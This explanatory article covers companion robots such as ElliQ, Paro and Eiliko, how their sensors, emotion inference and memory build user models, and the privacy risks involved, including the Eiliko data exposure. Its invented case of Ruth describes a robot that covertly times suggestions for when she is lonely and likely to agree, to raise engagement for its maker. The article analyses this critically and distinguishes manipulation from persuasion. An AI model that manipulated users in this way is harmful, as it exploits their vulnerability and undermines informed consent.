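# Companion robots that watch closely and influence covertly: how they would work and the ethical problems they raise

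## Companion robots and the kinds of influence they can have

A companion robot is a physical robot that keeps a person company, usually at home and over months or years. In the late twentieth century, most companion robots were robotic pets. Around 2000, engineers began to offer interactive robots for the care of older people, and companies now also sell them for children and for adults who want a lively robot on their desk. Some only cry and wriggle, while others hold conversations, store what they hear and start talking without a command.

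Unlike a chatbot on a phone, a companion robot is embodied, meaning it has a body that shares a room with the person. A robot on the side table of someone who lives alone is there at breakfast, during the afternoon nap and when the phone rings, and its sensors can pick up much of this. That puts it in an unusually good position to collect information about its owner and to affect what its owner does. Products vary greatly in how far they use that position.

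### Three robots on sale

ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small lamp beside a touch screen. It has no face, but its head swivels and lights up. The company sells it only in the United States, for people aged 60 and over who spend most of the day alone, and did not design it for people with severe cognitive impairment. ElliQ starts conversations, unlike a smart speaker, which waits for a command. According to *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), it can light up and speak when its owner walks into the room, suggest stretching exercises, give medication reminders and help the owner reach relatives. In *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026), Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, puts the number of contacts at 45 a day, while *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (Small, 2026) puts it at 30.

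Oitzman and Demaitre report that ElliQ also tracks shifts in its owner's sleep, mood and daily activity and can alert relatives or clinicians to a change. Its software can use ordinary talk, such as about a trip to the market, to score how well the person still manages everyday tasks. The company's accounts of the camera do not quite match. On the ElliQ website, it tells buyers that the cameras are motion detectors that record nothing, except for video calls and selfies, while Oitzman and Demaitre describe balance and fall-risk assessments that use the camera.

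On ElliQ's June 2026 price list, membership cost $249 at the start, plus $39 a month for buyers who committed to two years, $49 for one year or $59 for a single month. Small speaks of "thousands" of users. The person who lives with the robot is often not the one who pays for it. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* names New York, Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin and Washington among the states where public agencies give the robot away in a pilot project. Washington's Medicaid programme, which covers health care for people on low incomes, began to reimburse it in 2026, according to *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), which Skuler co-wrote.

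Paro, a robot baby seal, does not talk. It responds to touch and to its name, and cries for attention. Berlinger and colleagues explain that it is meant to reduce anxiety without drugs in older people with dementia, often in care homes. Takanori Shibata began developing animal robots for therapy at a Japanese national research institute in 1993, and the seal's eighth generation went on sale in Japan in 2005. The Japanese space agency JAXA has a page on the seal, *PARO*, because someone has proposed it as company for astronauts. According to that page, the US Food and Drug Administration certified Paro as a medical device in 2009, and Medicare and private insurers accept claims for prescribed therapy with it. Its market covers 30 countries, according to *Meet Japanese Companies with Quality*, from Japan's trade-promotion agency, JETRO. Public figures on price and sales are old. In 2013, The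 Fiscal Times' *7 Robots That Can Help Aging Americans* gave a price of $6,000, or $200 a month to lease, and sales of over 2,000 in Japan and about 100 in the United States.

Energize Lab's Eiliko is far smaller and cheaper. It clips onto a bag or sits on a desk and reacts to touch and voice, according to Notebookcheck's *Eiliko*. Notebookcheck's *Eiliko pre-orders go live* adds that it weighs 70 grams, connects to Wi-Fi and needs no subscription. The shop page for Energize Lab's *Eilik*, an older and larger robot, still listed Eiliko at $59.90 in June 2026, about what one month of ElliQ costs without a longer commitment. A language model generates Eiliko's replies, and the service behind it keeps a profile of each user. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), which draws on an investigation by The Verge, reports 68,000 robots in use and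 more than 31,000 profiles of children in the company's data.

Language models let robots such as Eiliko and ElliQ hold an open conversation. Earlier talking robots followed scripts in which designers had written a reply to each phrase they expected and a stock answer for anything else. A language model can reply to sentences nobody foresaw. It is a program that developers train on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, then train further to give useful replies. In a typical design, speech-recognition software turns the owner's words into text, and the robot's software adds instructions about the character to present, the last stretch of conversation, and notes from earlier days. The model continues this text a word or part of a word at a time, and a synthetic voice reads out the result. The model usually keeps nothing from one day to the next. If the robot mentions the name of the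 owner's cat again on Thursday, that is because the software saved it on Monday and put it back into the text. Anyone who can edit the instructions or the notes can therefore change how the robot talks.

Such notes, and whatever the software infers from them, make up the robot's user model, its stored record of one person. Personalisation means changing the robot's behaviour based on that record.

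### Why people want an attentive robot

Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, has had an ElliQ for about four years. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he felt like a "dummy" talking to it at first, and that "it's like you have somebody living with you". He likes that it stores details about him, but he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. A bereaved user whom Fortune (2023) interviewed wondered whether she could have come through months of grief without hers. When she fell in her TV room, the robot picked up her call for help and dialled a neighbour, then her daughter. Dena Divelbiss, who is 63 and has chronic pain and early-onset Alzheimer's disease, told AARP that since installing the robot she exercises more, remembers her ten medications and has met new people.

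All of these benefits depend on the robot detecting something about the person and responding to it. Skuler describes a user who repeatedly said she felt unwell. The robot asked if it could alert her contact person, and she went to hospital, where doctors treated an infection that had turned into sepsis. This is a company's account of its own product, but a device that stored nothing and waited for commands could not have done the same.

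The alternatives to a companion robot also matter. *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026) follows Jan Worrell, who is 85 and lived alone on a remote corner of the Washington coast when local firefighters brought her an ElliQ. For someone in her position, the only realistic alternative to a robot may be no company for most of the day. Home carers and nursing homes cost more than many families can afford, and relatives often live far away.

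The figures on companion robots are less persuasive than the stories. In a survey by Intuition Robotics, 93% of users said that ElliQ helps reduce their loneliness, but the company was asking its own customers. New York State, which distributes the robot, reported a 95% reduction in loneliness, but according to Small this result is for people who had used it for at least 30 days, which leaves out anyone who gave up sooner. AARP mentions a more independent study by the MIT Media Lab, in which older Americans gained in self-acceptance and general well-being, but it had only 70 participants and lasted eight weeks. *Trends of Robot Therapy with Neurological Therapeutic Seal Robot, PARO* (Shibata and Coughlin, 2014) reports therapeutic effects in people from childhood to old age and no negative side effects, though Shibata invented the seal. It seems safe to say that many people who keep such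 a robot feel better for it, but how much better, and for how long, is much less certain.

### What a robot could do with its attention

An attentive robot would be more troubling if it were capable of close monitoring, covert influence and coordinated action. Close monitoring means observing one person often enough, and for long enough, that software can draw conclusions about their habits, health or mood. In a home, it also captures bystanders, who are people other than the robot's users, such as a visitor or a paid carer. Influence is covert when the person is unaware of its existence, method or purpose. Coordinated action means that the robot works with other devices or with people towards one result. ElliQ already does this in a limited way when, with the owner's consent, it sends a relative an update. With more extensive coordination, a robot would dim the lights and prompt the owner's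 daughter to ring just before it made a suggestion.

Much then depends on the objective, the quantity that developers build or train a system to increase. It might be the number of tasks the owner completes, or it might be engagement, meaning how much and how often a person uses the robot. The same sensors and voice can be used for either objective.

A companion robot can have several kinds of influence on a person. Suppose a man's doctor wants him to walk more, and his robot is designed to increase the number of walks he takes.

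Persuasion broadly means changing what someone believes or does. More narrowly, it means doing so by giving reasons the person can see and weigh. For example, the robot reminds the man of his doctor's advice and adds that rain is forecast from three o'clock. He can check both and still decide to stay in.

A nudge steers a choice by changing how the options are presented, without removing any of them. For example, a companion robot's screen might show "Go for a walk" each morning as the top and largest button, with the radio and the crossword underneath.

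Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. A companion robot could manipulate a widower without saying anything false about his late wife. If its software has registered that he agrees to almost anything when he feels guilty about her, the robot could bring up her love of walking just before it suggests going out.

Deception means deliberately getting someone to believe something false. For example, the robot deceives the man if it tells him that his daughter has been asking whether he went out today when she has not asked.

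These distinctions matter for autonomy, a person's ability to decide and act for reasons they recognise as their own. The weather forecast gives the man a reason to walk that he can accept or reject. The remark about his wife influences him through guilt, whether or not he would accept guilt as a reason to walk. The distinctions also matter for informed consent, which is voluntary agreement by someone who understands what they are agreeing to and can refuse or withdraw. Consent to reminders about walking does not include consent to the robot using his grief to influence him.

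Whether influence is hidden is a separate matter. A robot's maker can announce a nudge, and most people recognise a guilt trip while they are on the receiving end of it. Influence can be hidden in three ways:

- The person may not know that it happens. The man takes the brisk music before his usual walking time for ordinary radio, when the software chose it to get him moving.
- He may know that it happens but not how it works. He is aware that the robot is there to get him walking, and unaware that it times its suggestions for the moments when he has given in before.
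- He may be wrong about whom it serves. The route it recommends passes a café whose owner pays the robot's maker.

A company can be open about one of these and silent about another. Intuition Robotics has published a code of ethics, which Berlinger and colleagues reprint and analyse. In it, the company refers plainly to the AI's power to "promote and drive human behavior change" and acknowledges that users often trust and follow its unprompted recommendations, so anyone who reads the code can learn that the influence exists. The company's website outlines the method, which is to find times when the user is available. As for the purpose of the influence, the code forbids exploiting the relationship to sell further products. The company also promises a daily limit on the robot's overtures, without giving a number. The user must agree to any goal a family caregiver proposes, though health professionals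 can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions. All this is good evidence of what the company intends, but weaker evidence of what an owner understands when the robot lights up and suggests a stretch.

### The case of Ruth

Ruth, an invented person, is 79 and lives alone with a table-top robot. Her daughter, who lives several hours away, arranged it for her. A paid carer comes twice a week, and the robot's microphones pick up the carer's voice too.

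Over three weeks, the robot's software registers movement in Ruth's living room at three in the morning and, later, shorter answers to its morning greeting. It adds poor sleep to her user model, then an inference that she is lonely, which she has never mentioned. The robot waits until Sunday evening, shortly after her daughter's weekly call, because Ruth has tended to say yes at that hour. Then it suggests that she join an online card evening run by the robot's maker.

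Ruth may well enjoy the cards, and she may make friends there. She will also spend two more hours a week with the robot, which the maker records as engagement. She knows that the robot makes suggestions, but not that it has classed her as lonely or why the invitation came when it did. She cannot tell whether the card evening is meant to benefit her or the company.

Much of this is close to what products already do. ElliQ's maker says it tracks sleep and mood. The robot also picks times when its owner is available and offers online bingo with hundreds of other people. TechSpot reports that Eiliko's service had recorded that one user, a 52-year-old customer service worker, "currently feels isolated". The invented part is software that uses such records to time its suggestions, holding one back until the user is lonely because a lonely person is more likely to accept it.

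## How a robot observes a person and builds a model of them

To class Ruth as lonely, a robot's software has to turn sound, light or radio echoes into measurements, draw conclusions from them, and store the conclusions. The measurements are often good, but conclusions about mood are much less reliable, and once stored they can look as reliable as the other data.

### What each sensor records

A robot can carry several kinds of sensor, or receive data from devices elsewhere in the home.

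| Sensor | What it records | What software can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Speech and other sounds | Words, who is speaking, presence, gait from footsteps and, less reliably, mood |
| Camera | Images of the room and everyone in it | Identity, posture, falls, gait, activity, facial expression |
| Depth sensor | The distance to each point in view | Posture, gait and falls, from a three-dimensional outline |
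| Touch or pressure sensor | Contact, its place and its force | Stroking or rough handling; under a mattress, sleep and getting up |
| Home radar | Radio echoes from anything that moves | Presence, position, gait, breathing, sleep |

Some of these inferences are easy to overlook. The review *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (2026) describes a study of ten older people in which footstep sounds alone were enough to analyse how they walked at home. A microphone that Ruth accepts so that she can talk with the robot could therefore also track her gait. Heat-sensing infrared cameras don't make people anonymous, because anyone looking at the thermal image can still tell who is there and what they are doing, according to *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*.

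### How well radar works

Radar is probably the least familiar of these sensors in a living room. It works in the dark, doesn't form a picture and doesn't require the person to wear anything. A radar unit sends out radio pulses and uses the delay of each echo to measure the distance to whatever reflected it. Furniture returns the same echo every time, so software can subtract it and keep the echoes from whatever moves. A walking person's limbs shift the echoes in a pattern that reveals gait. Even when someone lies still, their chest moves enough for software to count breaths.

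*Using Legacy Polysomnography Data to Train a Radar System to Quantify Sleep* (Yin, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers stages of sleep from breathing and movement. The software locates the sleeper by finding the distance at which the radar echo varies most strongly at 6 to 36 cycles a minute, the range of human breathing. It then extracts one signal for breathing and one for larger movements from the echo at that distance. Radar cannot observe the brain, so a neural network infers the sleep stage from these two signals, for instance from the more regular breathing of deep sleep. The researchers tested the system on 47 older adults, 18 of whom had early Alzheimer's disease. It chose between waking, light sleep, deep sleep and REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements, and matched sleep technologists' classifications 79.5% of the time. However, the participants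 slept in a research facility rather than at home.

In real homes the results are more mixed. Boysen, Færevik and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing wearable and nearable devices for sleep monitoring*, gave 34 working adults in Norway a bedside radar and a wristband, both consumer products, and compared the devices' readings over 620 nights. Their estimates of total sleep differed by only 3.8 minutes on average, but could differ by more than an hour in either direction on a single night. The devices agreed poorly on how long people lay awake after first falling asleep, with a score of 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The study cannot show which device was right, since neither measures brain activity. But Boysen and colleagues cite a test of the same radar and other contactless devices on 35 older adults with other illnesses, in which all the devices overestimated sleep and missed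 time awake.

Software could therefore estimate fairly well how much Ruth sleeps over a month, but it would have much weaker evidence that she lay awake last Tuesday. It could also mistake someone else for her. In the Norwegian study, participants who shared a bed received a tape measure to help them limit the radar's range to the middle of the mattress. The researchers still discarded 88 of 708 pairs of recordings, mainly because the timing suggested that the radar had picked up a partner or that the participant had slept on the sofa.

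Radar can also follow people through the day. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* describes a system that tracks activity, gait and bathroom use, trained on recordings from real homes. It was 93% accurate for people whose data were in the training set and 86% accurate for new people. *The reliability and validity of a non-wearable indoor positioning system* compared a radar sensor with a pressure-sensitive walkway as 35 older adults walked in an outpatient setting, and found very small average differences between the two. The radar's readings of normal walking were associated with scores on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory and thinking. So a device that measures only how Ruth walks may provide some evidence about her memory and thinking.

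Radar systems that locate people have more trouble with a new room than with a new person. In *HOMER*, Chai, Zhu and Li (2026) tested three such systems and scored them from 0 to 100 on how well they found each person and drew a tight box around them. One older system scored 31.8 in rooms from its training data and 19.1 in a new room. Another fell from 22.3 to 6.4. The researchers' own system, HOMER, stayed at about 25 in the new room, where it found roughly three-quarters of the people. But it also produced 1.45 confident detections for every person present. Some of the extra detections came from a strongly reflecting object that was in none of the training rooms. In Ruth's flat, an error like this could add a visitor to the record on an evening she spent alone.

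All these results come from fixed devices and research equipment. A robot can carry the same sensors, but a bedside radar has to point at the sleeper's chest, and Ruth may move the robot to another shelf.

### Mood and loneliness in the voice

*Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) notes that researchers have long tested emotion recognition on clean recordings, often of actors. Spontaneous speech is harder to classify. In a 2025 competition, research teams had to sort podcast clips into eight categories: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral (*Lessons Learnt*, 2025). The winning system, *MEDUSA* (2025), labelled only 43% of the clips correctly. Random guessing would get 12.5%, so the voice clearly carries information about emotion.

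Recognising emotions in speech is difficult partly because nobody has reliable labels for them. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) measured how well people agreed when labelling the emotions of 65 patients and relatives recorded in real consultations. It used kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.76 for happiness, 0.32 for sadness, 0.08 for fear and 0.01 for surprise. If people cannot agree on which voices sound afraid, developers have little to train a fear detector on and no firm way to tell whether it works.

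For a companion robot, detecting loneliness matters more than detecting surprise. In *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis*, Khandode, Kosuri and colleagues (2026) used telephone interviews with 310 older adults to try to predict how lonely they had said they were. People who spoke more about others tended to be less lonely, and people who expressed more uncertainty tended to be lonelier. Predictions from the sound of the voice alone had a correlation of 0.195 with the reported scores, compared with 0.283 for the words alone and 0.298 for both together. The square of 0.298 is about 0.09, so the combined predictions accounted for about 9% of the differences between people's scores.

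Khandode and colleagues cite an earlier study with far better results, in which software identified very lonely people with 95.6% accuracy. That study used structured questions about daily life and sorted people into groups, which may be easier than predicting a score from a looser conversation. Their own study also found that word categories associated with loneliness in white participants did not work for Black participants. They recommend using such analysis only alongside existing assessments. A robot that concludes from a few short replies that Ruth is lonely has much less evidence than a whole interview would provide.

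### The dispute over faces

The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that basic emotions such as happiness, anger and fear each have a distinct facial expression that people everywhere recognise. If he is right, a camera and good software should be able to read Ruth's feelings from her face.

Many researchers now doubt that faces reliably mirror emotions. Lee, Hwang and Kim (2026) write in *From seeing to showing* that the question "remains highly contested". People learn rules about which feelings to show in company, and they can suppress an expression while the feeling itself hardly changes. Lee and colleagues also describe a classic experiment in which people's spontaneous expressions varied widely, while posed ones looked more like the "typical" expression of an emotion. Software trained on posed faces may therefore learn expressions that people seldom make. Some feelings may have no distinctive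 expression at all. *More than just smiling* found no specific facial pattern for five positive emotions, including awe and being moved.

The best evidence for reading faces comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study of 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, and the patterns were similar across cultures. This suggests that faces reveal something about emotion, which is compatible with the view in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that people do smile more when they are happy, but that the link between feeling and expression is "weak and variable". A weak link can show up clearly across 45,000 reactions and still be of little use for judging how one person feels at a given moment.

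Experiments closer to a robot's situation support the doubters. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people aged 22 to 90 talked with a humanoid robot in a laboratory. Face-reading software matched the emotion they reported 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The software most often detected disgust and anger, although most participants said they felt happy, calm or attentive. The researchers attributed this to a "poker face" that makes people look stern when they concentrate on talking to a machine.

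A language model that analysed the participants' words did better, at 45%. It recognised happiness in 12 of 14 cases but missed calm in 7 of 9. It sometimes mistook the emotion in a story for the speaker's current mood, labelling someone who cheerfully recounted an old fright as frightened. The study used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so a robot might now judge emotion from words more accurately.

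Better cameras would not let a robot reliably read feelings from faces, because people do not always show what they feel. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), software classed 15 of 24 participants as neutral throughout a drive designed to feel unsafe. The researchers checked the videos and found no visible reactions that the software had missed.

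Older people may be even harder to read. In *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults*, Sato and Saito (2024) found only three studies that compared how closely facial muscle activity tracks feelings in different age groups. In two of them, the match was weaker in older adults than in young adults. A robot that spent a year with Ruth might learn her own expressions instead of relying on averages, but she would first have to tell it many times how she felt.

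### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector gives many false alarms if it often checks for something rare. Suppose Ruth's robot checks her mood every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, and she is distressed at 2% of the checks. Suppose also that the detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it raises an alarm at 90% of the checks when she is distressed, and 95% specificity, meaning it raises no alarm at 95% of the checks when she is not. These assumptions are generous, given the results above.

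- Ruth is distressed at 96 × 0.02 = 1.92 checks a day. The detector catches 90% of them, which makes about 1.7 true alarms.
- She is not distressed at the other 94.08 checks. The detector gets 5% of them wrong, which makes about 4.7 false alarms.
- The share of alarms that are right is 1.73 ÷ (1.73 + 4.70), or 27%.

False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are 49 times as many calm checks as distressed ones. Specificity would have to rise to about 98.2% for just half of the alarms to be right. The robot could wait for two alarms in a row, which would help a great deal if each error were independent of the last. But a cold that changes Ruth's voice, or a lamp that casts a shadow across her face, could cause the same error all evening.

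The harm a false alarm does depends on how the robot responds. If it asks Ruth whether she is all right, she can say yes, though she may tire of being asked five times a day for no reason. If the software silently stores each alarm as an episode of distress, after 30 days her record will contain about 141 false episodes and 52 real ones. Anyone who reads it, including her daughter, would get the impression that Ruth is very unhappy.

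### From readings to a user model

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personalisation from two simpler ways in which a robot's behaviour can change. In customisation, Ruth turns up the volume herself. In adaptation, the robot speaks louder whenever the room is noisy, whoever is in it. In personalisation, the software works out from Ruth's history that she misses words in the evening, and raises the volume for her then. The software keeps revising her user model, often without her instruction.

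Andriella and colleagues divide the process into inputs, modelling and outputs. The inputs are what the robot observes, including Ruth's stable characteristics, such as her first language; her behaviour, from a passing smile to a daily routine; task-related measures, such as her score in a memory game; and direct feedback, such as "stop asking me about exercise".

Modelling turns these inputs into preferences, profiles and habits:

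- **Preferences** are what she likes, for example a brisk manner and no jokes before breakfast.
- **Profiles** describe what she is like: 79, slightly deaf, quick at word games, lonely.
- **Habits** are patterns in time, such as being up at three in the morning or tending to say yes on Sunday evenings.

Some of these entries are easier to check than others. Ruth can confirm a preference in one sentence, and software can test a habit by counting how often it occurs. A trait such as loneliness is harder to check because no sensor measures it and Ruth may not want to discuss it.

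Outputs are changes in the robot's behavior. A robot with a body can vary its posture, gaze, movements, timing and distance from the person, as well as its words. It can use the same entry in its model of the person to be more considerate or to steer them.

A companion robot can build a deep and broad model of a person, since it may live with them for years and talk with them about anything. According to Andriella and colleagues, the broader the model, the less reliable it is. A robot that only leads physiotherapy exercises needs to model a few things about Ruth, and can check them every session. A companion robot collects scattered remarks about her health, marriage and neighbours, and much of what they describe will change.

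### How conversation becomes memory

The notes that carry a conversation over from one day to the next can be short written sentences. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a typical way to produce them:

1. Software saves each conversation with its date.
2. Every few sessions, a language model reads the new conversations and writes down short facts about the user.
3. The model compares these with the facts already in storage, adds the new ones and updates those that have changed.
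4. After 50 new facts, the software merges entries that are similar in meaning and date from within a week of each other.
5. When the user next asks for something, the software retrieves only the most relevant facts.

Suppose Ruth says one morning, "I was up half the night, and Ellen's so busy with her new job." The model might store that Ruth slept badly on that date, that someone called Ellen matters to her, and that Ellen has a new job. How much it keeps depends on its instructions. Those in *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory, require one fact per entry, so a remark about a son and a home monitor becomes two entries. They also tell the model to keep stable personal facts that come up only in passing, such as family relationships and recurring habits. Under such instructions, the software would record personal facts from remarks that Ruth may consider small talk.

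The software usually retrieves stored entries by similarity of meaning. A separate program turns each stored sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. It does the same with what Ruth has just said, and the software picks the entries whose lists are closest. A remark about a quiet weekend can therefore bring up an entry about Ellen's job, even though they share no words.

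The simplest alternative is to give the model every stored fact each time, which *PersistBench* (2026) describes as common in deployed chatbots. *PersistBench* tests for two harms. The model may bring up a fact from one part of a user's life where it does not belong, as when Ruth asks for a soup recipe and gets a comment on her bereavement. Stored facts may also make the model more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

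In *M2HRI* (2026), robots with long-term memory were better at recalling earlier conversations and respecting users' preferences. Robots without it could still converse sensibly, but impersonally. Memory can also guide physical action. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a research system for home robots that keeps facts about its user in ordinary text files. If the files include a preference for sugar-free drinks, the system can consider this when the user asks for afternoon tea. The stored text affects which task the robot attempts, but does not directly control its motors.

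### How an early mistake can confirm itself

Suppose Ruth gives short answers to the morning greeting because her hearing aid is failing. The robot has only three weeks of data on her, so its software relies on a general assumption that old people who live alone are lonely. It adds "Ruth is lonely" to her profile.

The robot now talks to her more often. Ruth can't hear it properly and finds this tiring, so her answers get even shorter, and the software counts them as further evidence of loneliness. One evening she mentions that the house is quiet. The software retrieves the entry about loneliness, and the language model asks whether she misses having people around. "I suppose so," she says, to be polite, and the next update adds "Ruth would like more company". Her profile now has two entries that support each other, although both result from the problem with her hearing aid.

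Andriella and colleagues describe this kind of loop. Software can give more weight to behaviour that fits its model than to behaviour that contradicts it, and people adjust to how a robot treats them. The usual checks may not help, because the system predicted short answers and got them, so it is doing well by its own measure. The loop requires only a wrong guess that affects what the robot does next. How often this happens with robots in homes is still an open question, because Andriella and colleagues draw on workshops and earlier research, much of it about recommendation systems and other software.

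The software can break the loop by asking Ruth directly, by occasionally behaving as though the entry were false, or by letting old entries fade. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) uses fading in a robot that tracks what its user knows about it. Each item has a probability that falls over time unless the item comes up again. The software converts this probability into words, such as "very likely", before passing it to the language model, whereas the plain entry "Ruth is lonely" would not express any doubt. Fading has to be selective, however, so that the robot does not forget facts such as a penicillin allergy just because they have not come up recently.

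### What runs all day, and where

Only a presence sensor, a microphone and a program that detects speech have to run continuously, so that the robot can greet Ruth when she comes in and answer her when she speaks. Speech recognition, face analysis and the language model need to run only when the sensor or the program triggers them.

The bedside radar in the Norwegian study similarly starts recording when it detects movement. It produced 2,162 recordings, compared with 1,171 from the wristband, and many of the extra recordings were of someone moving about without going to sleep. A sensor triggered by movement in Ruth's bedroom would also record the carer who comes in to change the sheets.

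A robot that plugs into the wall can keep its sensors on all day, but a portable one can run them only as long as its battery lasts. A 20 watt-hour battery, about what a large phone has, lasts 20 hours if the electronics draw one watt and two hours if they draw ten. A 70-gram robot like Eiliko only has room for a much smaller battery.

Accurate estimates can also take a lot of computing power. Chai and colleagues report that HOMER needs about 82 billion calculations for each estimate of where people are, 15 times as many as the best older system. A robot with a small battery would have to make such estimates less often or send the data elsewhere for processing.

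The two signals that Yin and colleagues extract each contain ten readings a second. At two bytes a reading, eight hours of sleep produce just over one megabyte of data, about as much as one uncompressed video frame of modest resolution. Even a slow home connection can easily send that, and a company could store years of it for almost nothing. The Norwegian radar automatically uploads its sleep data to the manufacturer's server over the owner's Wi-Fi.

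A robot can process some of its data in the home. Chai and colleagues plan to run their system on the device, so that no radar data have to leave the home. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) explores an AI companion that runs on small local hardware, where the language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. The most capable language models run in data centres, so a robot that uses one has to send out at least the words of the conversation, along with any stored facts about Ruth that the software includes.

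## Who receives the data and who can change the robot

When Ruth tells her robot that she was up half the night, her words may reach the robot's maker, the supplier of its language model and, in some form, her daughter. Some of these recipients can also change the robot, for example by sending it a new instruction or goal. This power is separate from the ability to read the data, and it matters more for covert influence.

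### Privacy as expected flow

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. This explains, better than a definition of privacy as secrecy, why Ruth can tell her doctor how she sleeps without losing privacy. Five things describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. Ruth's doctor may pass her sleep record to a specialist who is treating her. But if the doctor sells the same record to a mattress company, Ruth has good reason to object, even though the information is no more sensitive than before.

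Companion robots are hard to judge in this way because they are too new to have settled norms. A robot like ElliQ can serve as both a friend and a heart monitor, and people have different expectations about how each will share their information.

Expectations can also shift. Akalin and Giaretta (2026), in *From Chat Control to Robot Control*, observe that people have grown used to street cameras and often accept them as the price of security. If people got used to robots that send everything they hear to a company, those robots would pass a crude version of the test. Nissenbaum's stricter version also evaluates whether a new flow serves the purposes of the setting. One purpose of a home is to let people talk privately, even if many of them no longer expect to.

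### What people expect of a home robot

For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 Americans in March and April 2024, all of whom owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers combined the features of five robots on sale, including Energize Lab's Eilik, into a description of one robot that could recognise people and voices, personalise its behaviour, map the home and connect to the internet. To make participants believe the robot was a real product, the researchers said they were helping a robot company collect opinions. They revealed the deception afterwards.

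Participants imagined buying the robot for themselves, a child, an older adult or the whole household, and then using it for education, medical care or therapy. The interviewers did not mention privacy or security until the last part of the interview, so participants raised any earlier worries about them unprompted.

About half the participants had never come across the term "social robot", and most explained it by comparison with products they knew, such as Alexa or ChatGPT. They feared misinformation from robots that teach and unreliability in robots that give medical help, and they were uneasy about what software could infer from their data. They wanted physical privacy controls and a visible sign when the robot was collecting data. For a child's robot, they wanted complete control and to be asked for permission each time it used the child's data. Many were still interested in having a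 social robot.

Participants expected HIPAA, the US health privacy law, to protect what a robot collected for medical purposes, but Bell and colleagues point out that it currently does not. HIPAA applies to health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, not to everyone who holds health information. If Ruth told her nurse and her robot the same thing about her bladder, HIPAA would require only the nurse to keep it confidential.

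The study had 19 participants, mostly well educated and aged 35 to 54, so it can show what kinds of expectations people have, but not how common each is. The participants were also guessing what an older person or a child would want. Someone who has lived with a robot for four years may worry less than the participants did, or may have found new reasons to worry.

### Companies, workers and relatives

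Ruth would expect the robot's maker to handle some of her data to run the service. She might not expect it to keep transcripts for years or compile a description of her character. Other companies may also receive the data. The Mozilla Foundation (2025) warns that a connected toy can send information to companies that have data-sharing agreements with its vendor.

The language model often comes from another company, whose name may appear nowhere on the robot. That company's contract with the robot's maker determines how long it keeps Ruth's words and the stored facts sent with them, and she has probably never seen that contract. Bell and colleagues warn that if the company uses this data for training, the model may memorise personal details and leak them. The company can also change how the robot talks by replacing the model with a newer one.

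People sometimes see the data too, because developers often pay workers to label recordings so that software can learn from them. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers labelling images from test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had shared some of the images in social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the people in the test had agreed to the recording, but they surely didn't expect workers to share the images on social media.

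A remote operator can watch a room live through a robot and act in it. When the company 1X opened orders for its humanoid home robot NEO in 2025, it said its staff could guide the robot through unfamiliar chores if the owner approved. People do things in front of a machine that they would not do in front of a stranger, so Ruth would always need to know whether an operator was watching.

Other robots are made for a remote person to use. Akalin and Giaretta describe AV1, a small robot that takes a sick child's place in the classroom so that the child can follow the lesson from home and talk to the teacher. More than 1,600 were active across Europe in December 2021. The teacher and classmates know that the child is listening, but they would not expect the child's family to be listening too.

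Ruth may have more to hide from her relatives than from a company. She might want her daughter to hear about a fall at once but not about three bad nights, because her daughter would start talking about a care home. An alert about a "change in mood" could reveal something Ruth had decided to keep to herself. Sending a sleep record to her doctor, who is bound by confidentiality, fits what people expect of medicine. Sending a record of her moods fits less well, partly because the doctor may mistake the robot's unreliable guesses for measurements.

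### The Eiliko case

In October 2026, The Verge published an investigation of Eiliko, Energize Lab's small desk robot. The security researcher Sammy Azdoufal had been able to read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots, according to TechSpot's account of the investigation. That is an average of about 190 per robot. The largest share of the data came from the United States.

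Energize Lab's service had also analysed the conversations and built profiles with names, ages, birthdays, occupations, relationships and personality traits. It stored these with email addresses and IP addresses, which can reveal a person's rough location. The profile of the customer service worker who "currently feels isolated" also described her as kind, hardworking and someone who "has difficulty trusting family members". Azdoufal could search the whole database by keyword. When he entered "suicide", he found passages in which users had asked about death.

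Short audio recordings and photographs of children were at web addresses that anyone could open. Most of the recordings TechSpot describes were brief commands to the robots, but a longer one had a baby crying in the background.

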